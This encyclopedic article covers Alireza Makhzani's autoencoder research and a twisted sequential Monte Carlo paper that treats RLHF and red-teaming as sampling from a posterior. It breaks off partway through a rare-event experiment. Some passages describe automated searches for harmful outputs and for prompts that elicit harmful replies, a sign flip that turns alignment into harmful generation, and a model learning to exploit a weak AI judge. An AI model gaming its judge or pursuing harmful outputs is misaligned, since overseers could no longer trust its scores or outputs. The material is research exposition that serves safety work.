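# Alireza Makhzani on probabilistic inference and steering language models

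## Makhzani's career and his autoencoders

Alireza Makhzani is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute. He works mainly on generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans, Makhzani and Roger Grosse treated several ways of steering a language model, including training on human feedback and automated searches for harmful outputs, as one problem of sampling from a probability distribution. The paper matters for AI safety because it offers a way to draw such samples and a way to measure how far any method's samples are from the intended distribution. Zhao and Brekelmans share first authorship, and Makhzani and Grosse share senior authorship.

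### Career

Makhzani earned a bachelor's degree at Amirkabir University of Technology (Tehran Polytechnic) in 2010. He then went to the University of Toronto, where he completed a master's in 2012 and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering in 2017 under Brendan Frey. As a doctoral student he interned at Google Brain in 2015, working on generative models of images, and at Google DeepMind in 2016, working on reinforcement learning for the video game StarCraft II. The Vector Institute gives these details in its biography of him, which also lists him as an adjunct professor in his old department and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chair comes with long-term research funding and is meant to attract AI researchers to Canada and keep them there.

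The Vector Institute still lists him as a faculty member. It is less clear whether he still holds the chair. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the programme, does not name him in its 2026 list of chairs, but the list also omits some current holders. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, has 22 entries under his name from 2014 to 2024, including a few workshop versions of later conference papers. They cover topics such as data compression, optimisation methods and quantum physics simulations, and the earliest are about autoencoders.

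### The k-sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a code and reconstructs the input from it. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the input x (the pixels of an image, say) into a list of numbers z, the latent code. The other half, the decoder, turns z back into an approximation of the input, x̂. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, started from a shallow version:

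z = f(Px + b),  x̂ = Wz + b′

Here P and W are weight matrices, b and b′ are offsets, and f is a fixed function applied to each entry. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² across the dataset. The data needs no labels because each input is its own target.

A network with a large enough code could copy its input and learn nothing of interest, so the designer has to restrict the code. In his doctoral work, Makhzani explored two kinds of restriction. One limits how many entries of the code can be nonzero, and the other controls how the codes for the whole dataset are distributed.

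The k-sparse autoencoder takes the first route. The encoder computes z = Wᵀx + b, using the same weights as the decoder. The network then keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. It reconstructs the input from the survivors alone, and training updates only the weights attached to them. Suppose that k = 2 and the encoder produces

z = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.3, 0.1).

The sparse code is then (0.9, 0, 0, 1.3, 0), and the reconstruction is 0.9 times the first column of W plus 1.3 times the fourth, plus the offset. The code can be longer than the input because the compression comes from the zeros. The experiments on handwritten digits used 1,000 hidden units for 784 pixels.

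Researchers were already using sparse codes before 2013. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each input, which is slow. Other researchers had added penalties that made each hidden unit active only rarely across the dataset, but these penalties did not guarantee a sparse code for any particular input. Makhzani and Frey's rule guarantees a sparse code for every input by construction, using only matrix multiplication and sorting.

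A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which this single pass picks the right units. Suppose an input is a combination of k unit-length columns of W, with positive coefficients ranging from z₁ (the largest) to zₖ (the smallest). Let μ be the largest overlap (the absolute inner product) between any two columns of W. If kμ ≤ zₖ/(2z₁), the k largest entries of Wᵀx belong to exactly those k columns. Overlaps can then change each entry by at most half the smallest coefficient, so no other column's entry can exceed theirs. Makhzani and Frey inferred that a trained network with low reconstruction error must have columns that overlap little. This goes further than the theorem, whose condition is sufficient but not necessary.

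To test the features, they trained each network without labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its codes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the k-sparse autoencoder reached an error rate of 1.35% with k = 25. The best rival, an autoencoder that combined two kinds of random noise, reached 1.60%, and raw pixels gave 7.20%. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the best k-sparse error rate was 8.6%, against 9.5% for the best rival. With k = 10, the MNIST error rose to 2.10% because the features became whole digits rather than reusable strokes. The k-sparse autoencoder lost its advantage when the researchers trained the full networks further on labelled data. A deep autoencoder regularised by dropout (random deletion of units) then did better on both datasets, with an MNIST error of 0.85% against 0.97% for the k-sparse network.

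A small k also caused a problem early in training. A few units were selected every time, and the rest, which Makhzani and Frey called "dead", never received an update. The two researchers addressed this by starting with a large k, such as 100, and lowering it steadily to the intended value over the first half of training.

### From image features to the inside of GPT-4

A decade later, researchers used the same rule for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. A single unit of a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal activations, hoping that each entry of the code, called a latent, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

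Many of these autoencoders enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the code to the training loss. The penalty pushes small entries to zero, but it also shrinks every entry that stays active. If a perfect reconstruction requires a latent value of 1.3 and λ = 0.2, minimising (1.3 − z)² + λ|z| gives z = 1.2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. Fixing k removes the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone and each selected latent can take whatever value reconstructs best.

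In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an L1 penalty shrinks latent values. They took trained autoencoders, kept the same latents active for each input, and searched for values that reconstructed the input better. The improved values were larger on average in the autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in the k-sparse ones. Correcting the values closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two kinds, so k-sparse training must also select better latents or learn better decoder weights.

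The team's largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken five-sixths of the way through the network. Dead units returned at this scale, and without countermeasures up to 90% of latents stopped responding. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Reconstruction error fell predictably as the number of latents grew, although larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

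An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without its latents being meaningful, so the team also tested the latents themselves. To check for known features, they measured how well the best single latent could perform each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging sentiment. They also removed one latent at a time from GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model. Each removal affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible output tokens, compared with about 60% for removing one raw coordinate of the activations. Larger autoencoders generally scored better on these measures.

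When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on the usual measure, which uses deleting the activations entirely as its baseline. Deleting them harms prediction so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues also warned that an explanation can seem right while being far too broad. One latent in earlier work responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" scored highly. Many of the GPT-4 latents still responded to a mixture of things.

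Another limitation they named was that the rule gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is. A variant called batch top-k relaxes this by keeping the N × k largest activations across a batch of N inputs, so each input uses k on average but can use more or fewer. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a tool for finding the kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, uses this variant with 3,000 latents and k = 50. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses the original rule to trace how a model's internal representations of two languages develop. Both papers credit Makhzani and Frey and are evidence that the method has spread, but neither compares it with simpler methods for the same task.

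When researchers did make that comparison in 2025, sparse autoencoders often did worse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on latents in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data and noisy labels. The latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a plain linear classifier on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on latents, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Their explanation of the failures is fair, since someone who already knows which concept to look for can collect examples and train a classifier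 directly. But it leaves sparse autoencoders with a much narrower use than originally hoped. A list of candidate concepts helps researchers form hypotheses, which they still have to test by other means.

### Adversarial autoencoders

Makhzani's other kind of restriction is on where codes fall. Decoding a random code can produce a new image, but an ordinary autoencoder leaves large regions of code space unused, and codes from those regions decode into nonsense. The remedy is to choose a distribution in advance and train the network so that its codes follow it.

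A prior is a probability distribution over possibilities before any evidence arrives. A posterior is the prior reweighted by the evidence and rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a smudged digit is either a 1 or a 7, with prior probability one half each, and that this smudge turns up in 3% of written 1s and 1% of written 7s. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.015 and 0.005. Dividing both by their sum, 0.02, gives posterior probabilities of 75% for a 1 and 25% for a 7. In a generative autoencoder, the possibilities are latent codes and the evidence is the image. The designer picks the prior p(z), typically a Gaussian, or bell curve. Computing the exact posterior over codes usually takes too much computation, because rescaling involves every possible code, so the encoder learns an approximation, q(z|x).

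Training also needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x, and an integral replaces it for continuous quantities. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that always lands heads. Then KL(q‖p) is log 2, about 0.69, while KL(p‖q) is infinite, because tails has probability one half under p and zero under q. KL(p‖q) therefore penalizes a q that misses some of what p produces much more heavily than KL(q‖p) does.

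The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced shortly before Makhzani's work, uses the lenient order of the KL divergence. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)), averaged over the training images. The second term pulls each image's code distribution towards the prior. In *Adversarial Autoencoders*, Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) replaced that term with adversarial training, the method used in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator network produces fake data and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish it from real data.

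In an adversarial autoencoder the contest takes place over codes. Encoding the entire dataset and pooling the results gives what the paper calls the aggregated posterior:

q(z) = ∫ q(z|x) p_d(x) dx

where p_d is the distribution of the data. The discriminator receives a vector and estimates the probability that it came from the prior rather than from this pool. The encoder learns to fool it. If the encoder succeeds completely, the pool has the same distribution as the prior, and a random draw from the prior lands in a region that the decoder knows how to handle.

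Training alternates between two phases on each small batch of data. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder update their weights to reduce reconstruction error. In the regularisation phase, the discriminator first learns to distinguish the encoder's current codes from samples of the prior, and the encoder then updates its weights to make its codes harder for the discriminator to distinguish from those samples.

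Matching the pooled codes to the prior has practical advantages over matching image by image. The encoder can assign each image a single definite code, which would make the variational loss infinite because a single point has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian. The designer also needs only samples from the prior, not a formula for it, which let Makhzani and colleagues arrange digits along a spiral "swiss roll". They also compared their method with a variational autoencoder on two-dimensional codes for MNIST, judging only by plots. Their method filled a Gaussian evenly where the variational autoencoder left holes, and it matched a mixture of ten Gaussians more closely.

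The firmer evidence comes from semi-supervised classification, where only a few training examples have labels. The encoder now produces a category y and a style code z, and the decoder uses both to rebuild the image. One discriminator pushes y towards selecting exactly one of ten classes, and another pushes z towards a Gaussian. After the usual two training phases, a third trains the encoder to predict the correct category on a small labelled batch. The table gives error rates on MNIST and on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed house numbers. Ladder networks and auxiliary deep generative models (ADGM) were rival semi-supervised methods.

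| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | MNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 25.80% | 8.73% | 47.50% |
| Best variational autoencoder | 3.33% | 2.40% | 36.02% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 1.90% | 1.60% | 17.70% |
| Ladder network | 1.06% | 0.84% | not reported |
| ADGM | 0.96% | not reported | 16.61% |

The adversarial autoencoder clearly beat the variational autoencoders of its day, but it was not the best method available. Trained without labels, it sorted MNIST digits into 30 clusters. The researchers then gave each cluster the label of its most confident validation example, which resulted in an error of 4.10%. Some clusters captured handwriting style as well as the digit, so upright and tilted 1s went into separate clusters.

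Makhzani and colleagues also reported that their model assigned higher probability to unseen images than its competitors did. They estimated these probabilities by fitting a smooth density to samples from the model, but warned that the available measures of this kind were "deeply flawed". Makhzani often returned to the problem of how to measure generative models properly in his later research, including his work on annealing and mutual information.

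He wrote three other papers on the design of autoencoders, the first two with Frey and the third alone. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), hidden units compete to be active across a batch of inputs. *PixelGAN Autoencoders* (2017) pairs an adversarially trained code with a decoder that generates an image pixel by pixel. *Implicit Autoencoders* (2018) uses one GAN for reconstruction and another for regularisation, so that the latent code can hold the abstract content of an image while the decoder supplies the fine detail.

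## Alignment as sampling from a posterior

Zhao and colleagues take the reasoning used for latent codes in generative autoencoders and apply it to whole texts. A pretrained language model is the prior, a score of each text serves as the evidence, and steering the model means sampling from the resulting posterior.

### The target distribution

Let s stand for a complete response to a prompt. The target distribution, from which one wants to sample, is

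σ(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / Z,  where Z = Σ p0(s) φ(s)

Here p0(s) is the probability of s under the base model, the pretrained model before any steering. A language model generates one token at a time, so p0(s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in s, each given the tokens before it. The potential φ(s) is a non-negative score of the whole text. The partition function Z is the sum of p0(s)φ(s) over every possible text, and dividing by it makes the target's probabilities sum to one.

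Scoring one text is easy, but computing Z is hard because it requires summing over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and each prompt has its own Z.

In a two-token example, the base model starts with A (probability 0.8) or B (0.2). The token y then follows A with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.5. The potential is 1 if the text ends in y and 0 otherwise. The base model produces Ay with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and By with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so Z = 0.14. The target therefore gives Ay a probability of 0.04/0.14 = 2/7 and By a probability of 5/7.

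A simpler way to get texts ending in y, letting the base model choose the first token and then forcing y at the second step, produces Ay 80% of the time instead of the target 29%. The first token has to depend on how likely y is to follow it, which in a longer text requires considering every possible continuation. The 2024 paper's sampling method uses learned estimates of this future score, called twist functions.

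When the potential is always 0 or 1, Z is also the probability that the base model meets the condition without steering. For example, if the condition is a harmful output, Z is the rate at which the base model produces one.

### Choosing the potential

The same formula describes different tasks depending on φ. In the table, r(s) is a reward model's score and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the score counts.

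| Task | Potential φ(s) |
|---|---|
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | exp(βr(s)) |
| Red-teaming (searching for harmful outputs) | exp(−βr(s)), or a classifier's probability that s is harmful |
| Verified reasoning | 1 if a verifier accepts the answer, otherwise 0 |
| Infilling | the base model's probability of continuing s with a given ending |
| Classifier control | the probability that s belongs to a chosen class, such as one-star reviews, raised to the power β |

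Infilling can also target prompts that elicit harmful replies, with a harmful reply as the given ending and s as part of the prompt. Raising the infilling potential to a very high power concentrates the target on whatever text makes the harmful reply most likely, regardless of how natural s sounds. Zhao and colleagues note the similarity to automated searches for adversarial prompts, which often produce gibberish.

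### RLHF as approximate inference

RLHF trains a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and then trains the language model to score well under it. If reward were the only goal, the best strategy would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that even a perfect reward model would not prevent it. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q is the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

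J(q) = E_q[r(s)] − (1/β) KL(q‖p0)

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q. (Many papers write β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(q) = −(1/β) E_q[log q(s) − log (p0(s) exp(βr(s)))]

With φ(s) = exp(βr(s)), the product p0(s) exp(βr(s)) equals Zσ(s), so

J(q) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q‖σ)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals σ and negative otherwise, so the best model is the target distribution itself. Training rarely reaches this optimum, but any increase in J lowers KL(q‖σ) proportionally. In this sense RLHF is approximate inference, in the same family of methods as the variational autoencoder.

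Suppose the base model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time and an unhelpful one 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 2, the helpful answer has weight 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the unhelpful one has weight 0.9, so the helpful answer's target probability is 45%. At β = 5, it is 94%. As β grows, the penalty approaches zero and the target probability of the best answer approaches 100%.

This argument was well established by 2024. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explained that a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness is equivalent to exact inference when actions have predictable results. Text generation meets that condition, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, looked for the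 distribution closest to the base model that satisfies chosen averages, such as how often texts refer to women. Korbak and colleagues then made this argument for RLHF specifically, and observed that steering a model during generation, without retraining it, is another way to approximate the same posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for AI agents that make a series of decisions.

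Korbak and colleagues used the equivalence to separate the problem of choosing the target, which they call modelling, from the problem of drawing samples from it, which they call inference. A steered model can fail at either. Zhao and colleagues' new contributions are mostly to inference. They introduced a way to learn the look-ahead estimates when only complete texts have scores, and bounds on how far a method's samples are from the target.

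### How literal the posterior is

A true posterior needs evidence with a definite probability under each hypothesis. Infilling qualifies because the evidence is the given ending, and the base model assigns it a probability. A classifier's output also qualifies at β = 1. A reward does not, because exp(βr(s)) can exceed 1. The usual fix is to imagine an event, "this text is optimal", whose probability is φ(s) divided by its largest possible value. That constant cancels in σ, so the target stays the same. But nobody observes such an event. Zhao and colleagues also note that the reinterpretation makes sampling no easier, because finding the largest value is itself hard. For RLHF, then, "posterior" is a useful mathematical description, but it does not mean that someone has learned something from data, and the derivation above does not depend on it.

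The role of the prior is a more serious problem. If two texts have the same potential, their relative probabilities under the target are the same as under the base model. For example, if the base model calls doctors "he" nine times out of ten and the reward model scores both pronouns equally, the steered model will do the same, even if sampling is perfect. The method of Khalifa and colleagues can address this because it constrains averages across many texts, but an ordinary reward for each text does not.

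If the base model p0 assigns a text zero probability, the aligned model must too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point for RLHF, where the penalty rules out giving such a text any positive probability. Language models seldom assign exact zeros, but a text with probability 10⁻²⁰ still needs an enormous potential to compete with ordinary ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore argues that training under a strong penalty mainly reweights what the base model can already do. Such training can make a rare good answer common, but new abilities require exploring texts that the base model is unlikely to write.

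Korbak and colleagues give reasons for sampling even in translation and summarisation, where they concede there is some case for returning only the best answer. They say that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Drawing many answers and choosing the one most consistent with the rest can do better. Sampling also helps in red-teaming, where a tester wants to see the range of a model's failures rather than the same one repeatedly.

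### Sampling a sharpened base model

If steering mostly reweights abilities the base model already has, sampling alone should recover much of the benefit of training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a target that needs no reward. They raised the base model's probability of each whole text to the fourth power and rescaled, which made likely texts much more likely. Zhao and colleagues had already given this kind of target as an example.

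Sharpening whole texts differs from low-temperature sampling, the common practice of sharpening each next-token choice. As in the two-token example, the right first step depends on what follows. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours the first opening, by 0.16 to 0.12, while squaring the probabilities of the openings favours the second, by 0.36 to 0.16.

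Karan and Du sampled from this target with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that repeatedly revises one sample. The algorithm picks a random position in a draft, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability based on how likely each version is. They compared the results with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that reinforces answers that score above their group's average. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics.

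| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Whole-text sharpening | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
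| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming. Its samples were also more varied than GRPO's. When each method had many attempts at a problem, GRPO's advantage over the base model faded, while the sharpened model matched the base model.

The results support the idea that small base models can do more than ordinary sampling reveals, but some of the margins overstate the method's advantage. Low-temperature sampling alone produced most of the gain in every row. The largest lead over GRPO was on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, where GRPO training had made the model worse. For every answer, the method also generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Because the target favors answers based only on their likelihood, the method works when likely answers tend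 to be correct and doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong.

### Training without the penalty

The derivation of RLHF as inference needs the KL penalty, but much recent reinforcement learning leaves it out. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. It also replaced the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which leaves less for the model to exploit. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, calls removing the penalty common practice and reports no resulting instability or over-optimisation.

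Other results are less favourable to dropping the KL penalty. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that the penalty made almost no difference to final scores, but kept it for stability in larger runs. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learning an arithmetic game from slightly outdated samples trained stably under two ways of applying the penalty, but not under two others or without it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether models keep earlier abilities while learning new ones. The usual penalty raised the average score across two domains in two comparisons (from 39.0 to 47.8 and from 36.2 to 39.8), but lowered it from 52.6 to 30.5 in a third. Reversing the order of the KL divergence gave a higher score than either the usual penalty or no penalty in all three.

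Without the penalty, σ is no longer the only optimum. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score −1, any model that is always correct is optimal, including one that gives the same correct answer in the same words every time. Even if training usually stops before the model has moved far, it may not reach σ, because many distributions lie at the same KL distance and the derivation does not determine which one the model will reach. This limits how far the posterior view can rely on early stopping, although *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance. The posterior view therefore describes standard RLHF accurately but penalty-free reasoning training poorly. Anyone can still choose σ as a target and sample from it by other means.

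### Errors in the scorer

A sampler can draw accurately from its target distribution and still produce the wrong texts. In one demonstration, Zhao and colleagues used a small model trained on children's stories and set φ to a classifier's toxicity probability raised to the tenth power. The result was a story about a girl named Lily who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe, cries, goes to hospital for a bandage and never returns to the park. The classifier rated it about 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "scared".

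The paper rightly presents the story as evidence that the method can control outputs, but the story also shows that the classifier can mistake harmless text for harmful text. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the inference worked but the modelling failed. A red team relying on this classifier would find sad stories and learn little about dangerous behaviour.

Staying close to the base model does not reliably correct such errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a weak AI judge, then used a stronger one to grade the results. The model learned to exploit the weak judge to a similar degree with no penalty for moving away from the base model and with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Human judgement is also inconsistent. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with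 one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

### Safety aims and misuse

The 2024 paper's impact statement lists three ways the work could improve safety: steering models more closely to human preferences, making automated red-teaming more efficient, and estimating or bounding the probability of rare behaviours. The last relies on estimating Z, which can cover harmful outputs too rare for ordinary testing to find.

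Zhao and colleagues warn in the same statement that "a single sign change" could turn a method for producing harmless text into one for producing harmful text. In the earlier example with β = 2, changing exp(βr(s)) to exp(−βr(s)) cuts the probability of the helpful answer from 45% to about 1.5%. They see the danger as coming from malevolent users with access to a model's weights, and judge that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, but they estimate neither. The need for access to the weights is also a weak safeguard for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

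The statement is joint, so it does not show Makhzani's own opinion separately. In the acknowledgements, he and Grosse thank the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme and Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, for their support.

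## How twisted sequential Monte Carlo steers a model

The potential φ scores only finished texts, so a model that writes token by token has to look ahead. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) does this with twist functions, which it uses to choose tokens and to decide which unfinished texts to continue. Statisticians developed the technique before anyone applied it to language models. In 2023 Alexander Lew and colleagues used ordinary SMC to steer language models, but looked no more than a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues learned estimates that reach to the end of the text.

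### Importance sampling

The simplest approach waits until each text is complete. It draws K texts from a proposal q, which can be any distribution that is easy to sample from, and gives each one an importance weight:

w(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / q(s)

The weight corrects for the mismatch between the proposal q and the target σ, so a text that q produces less often than σ would gets a larger weight. Picking one of the K texts with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate sample from σ, and the approximation improves as K grows. The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of the partition function Z.

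If the base model serves as the proposal, p0 cancels and the weight is φ(s). In the two-token example, where only texts ending in y score 1, ten draws from the base model contain 1.4 successes on average. About 22% of the time they contain none, and the method then has nothing to choose from. With a rarer condition, which the base model meets once in 100,000 texts, even 1,000 draws contain no successes 99% of the time.

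### Extend, weight, resample

SMC intervenes before the texts are finished. It keeps K partial texts, known as particles, and repeats three steps at each position t:

1. Extend every particle by drawing its next token from the proposal.
2. Give every particle a weight that reflects how promising it has become.
3. Draw K particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising particles tend to be copied and weak ones tend to disappear.

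With s₁:ₜ for the first t tokens of a text, the weight in the second step is

wₜ = [p0(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁)] × [ψₜ(s₁:ₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(s₁:ₜ₋₁)]

The first ratio corrects for the proposal, as in importance sampling. The second contains the twist function ψ, which estimates the expected potential of the completed text from the partial text, so the ratio measures how much the latest token changed that estimate. ψ is 1 before the first token, and the true potential φ replaces it at the last position.

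Multiplying the weights along a whole text cancels every intermediate twist and leaves p0(s)φ(s)/q(s), the ordinary importance weight. A poor twist function therefore wastes samples, but it does not change the distribution the method approaches as K grows.

### The optimal twist

The best possible twist is the average potential of all the ways the base model might finish the text:

ψ*ₜ(s₁:ₜ) = Σ p0(sₜ₊₁:T | s₁:ₜ) φ(s₁:T)

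The sum runs over all continuations up to the final position T. Multiplying ψ by a constant at any position makes no difference, because resampling depends only on relative weights. The optimal twist also satisfies a recursion, in which the twist of a partial text is the average twist of its one-token extensions:

ψ*ₜ(s₁:ₜ) = Σ p0(sₜ₊₁ | s₁:ₜ) ψ*ₜ₊₁(s₁:ₜ₊₁)

When the potential is always 0 or 1, the optimal twist is the probability that the base model will go on to meet the condition. In the example, these probabilities are ψ(A) = 0.05 and ψ(B) = 0.5. Applying the recursion once more, to the empty text, gives Z = 0.14.

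Suppose ten particles draw their first token from the base model and split as expected, into eight As and two Bs. The As have a total weight of 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 and the Bs have 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. SMC then resamples the particles before drawing the second token. Each resampled particle is B with probability 1.0/1.4 = 5/7, which matches B's probability under the target.

There is still a problem if the second token also comes from the base model. Only one in twenty of the surviving As will continue with y, and each one that does has a final weight of 1/0.05 = 20, compared with 2 for a B that continues with y. The proportions are right on average, but with ten particles a single such A can dominate the result.

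### Putting the twist into the proposal

A better proposal uses the twists to choose the tokens in the first place:

q(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁) ∝ p0(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁) ψₜ(s₁:ₜ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal and prove that, for given twists, it minimises the variance of the weights at each step. With this proposal, the first token in the example is A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, and the second token is always y. Every text therefore comes directly from the target distribution and has the same total weight, 0.14, so resampling is unnecessary.

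Normalizing this proposal requires a sum over the vocabulary, which is practical if one network outputs twists for all possible next tokens at once. The last token is harder because φ may come from a separate classifier that would have to score every possible ending. For that token, the method uses a learned approximation to φ and adjusts the final weight to correct for the difference.

These quantities have close counterparts in reinforcement learning. A Q-value is the future reward an agent can expect after taking a given action. If φ(s) = exp(βr(s)), the logarithm of the optimal twist is β times a "soft" Q-value, which averages exponentiated rewards instead of the rewards themselves. The twist function then corresponds to a critic, which judges actions, and the proposal corresponds to an actor, which chooses them.

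### Contrastive twist learning

Computing the optimal twists exactly would require summing over every continuation, so a neural network has to learn them. Contrastive twist learning (CTL) compares two distributions over partial texts at each length t. One is σ(s₁:ₜ), the distribution of the first t tokens of texts from the target. The other is the current approximation, πₜ(s₁:ₜ) ∝ p0(s₁:ₜ)ψₜ(s₁:ₜ). The loss adds up the KL divergences between them:

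L = Σₜ KL(σ(s₁:ₜ) ‖ πₜ(s₁:ₜ))

This order of the KL divergence penalizes giving too little probability to sequences that are likely under the target. That suits SMC because, if a good opening's twist value is far too low, resampling can discard the opening before the model completes it.

To reduce the loss, training adjusts the network in the direction

E_σ[∇ log ψₜ(s₁:ₜ)] − E_πₜ[∇ log ψₜ(s₁:ₜ)]

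where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The first term raises the twists of partial texts from the target (positive samples), and the second lowers the twists of partial texts from the current approximation (negative samples). Suppose that in the example both twists start at 1. The approximation then produces B 20% of the time, while the target produces it 71% of the time, so training raises ψ(B) and lowers ψ(A). The two terms balance once ψ(B) is ten times ψ(A), as in the exact solution.

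CTL draws negative samples from a proposal and reweights them by the current twists. Positive samples are harder to get because they have to reflect the target distribution. For infilling, the base model can write a long text whose final tokens serve as the given ending, which makes the earlier tokens an exact sample for that ending. If φ never exceeds 1, CTL can also use rejection sampling, which draws texts from the base model and keeps each with probability φ(s). When that takes too long, CTL draws complete texts with its current sampler and weights them by the true potential. Cutting a positive sample short at each position provides training data for every length.

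Other methods for learning twists use different training objectives. Soft Q-learning penalises violations of the recursion between one position and the next. SIXO trains a classifier to tell whether a partial text came from the target or the base model. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the base model's continuation will meet the condition.

### Sampling a rare event

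Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on text that the base model almost never produces. They used the same children's-story model as in the toxicity demonstration, a 33-million-parameter network trained on the TinyStories dataset. It wrote 10 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". The target distribution included only continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling can produce exact samples of these, but may take hundreds of thousands of draws.

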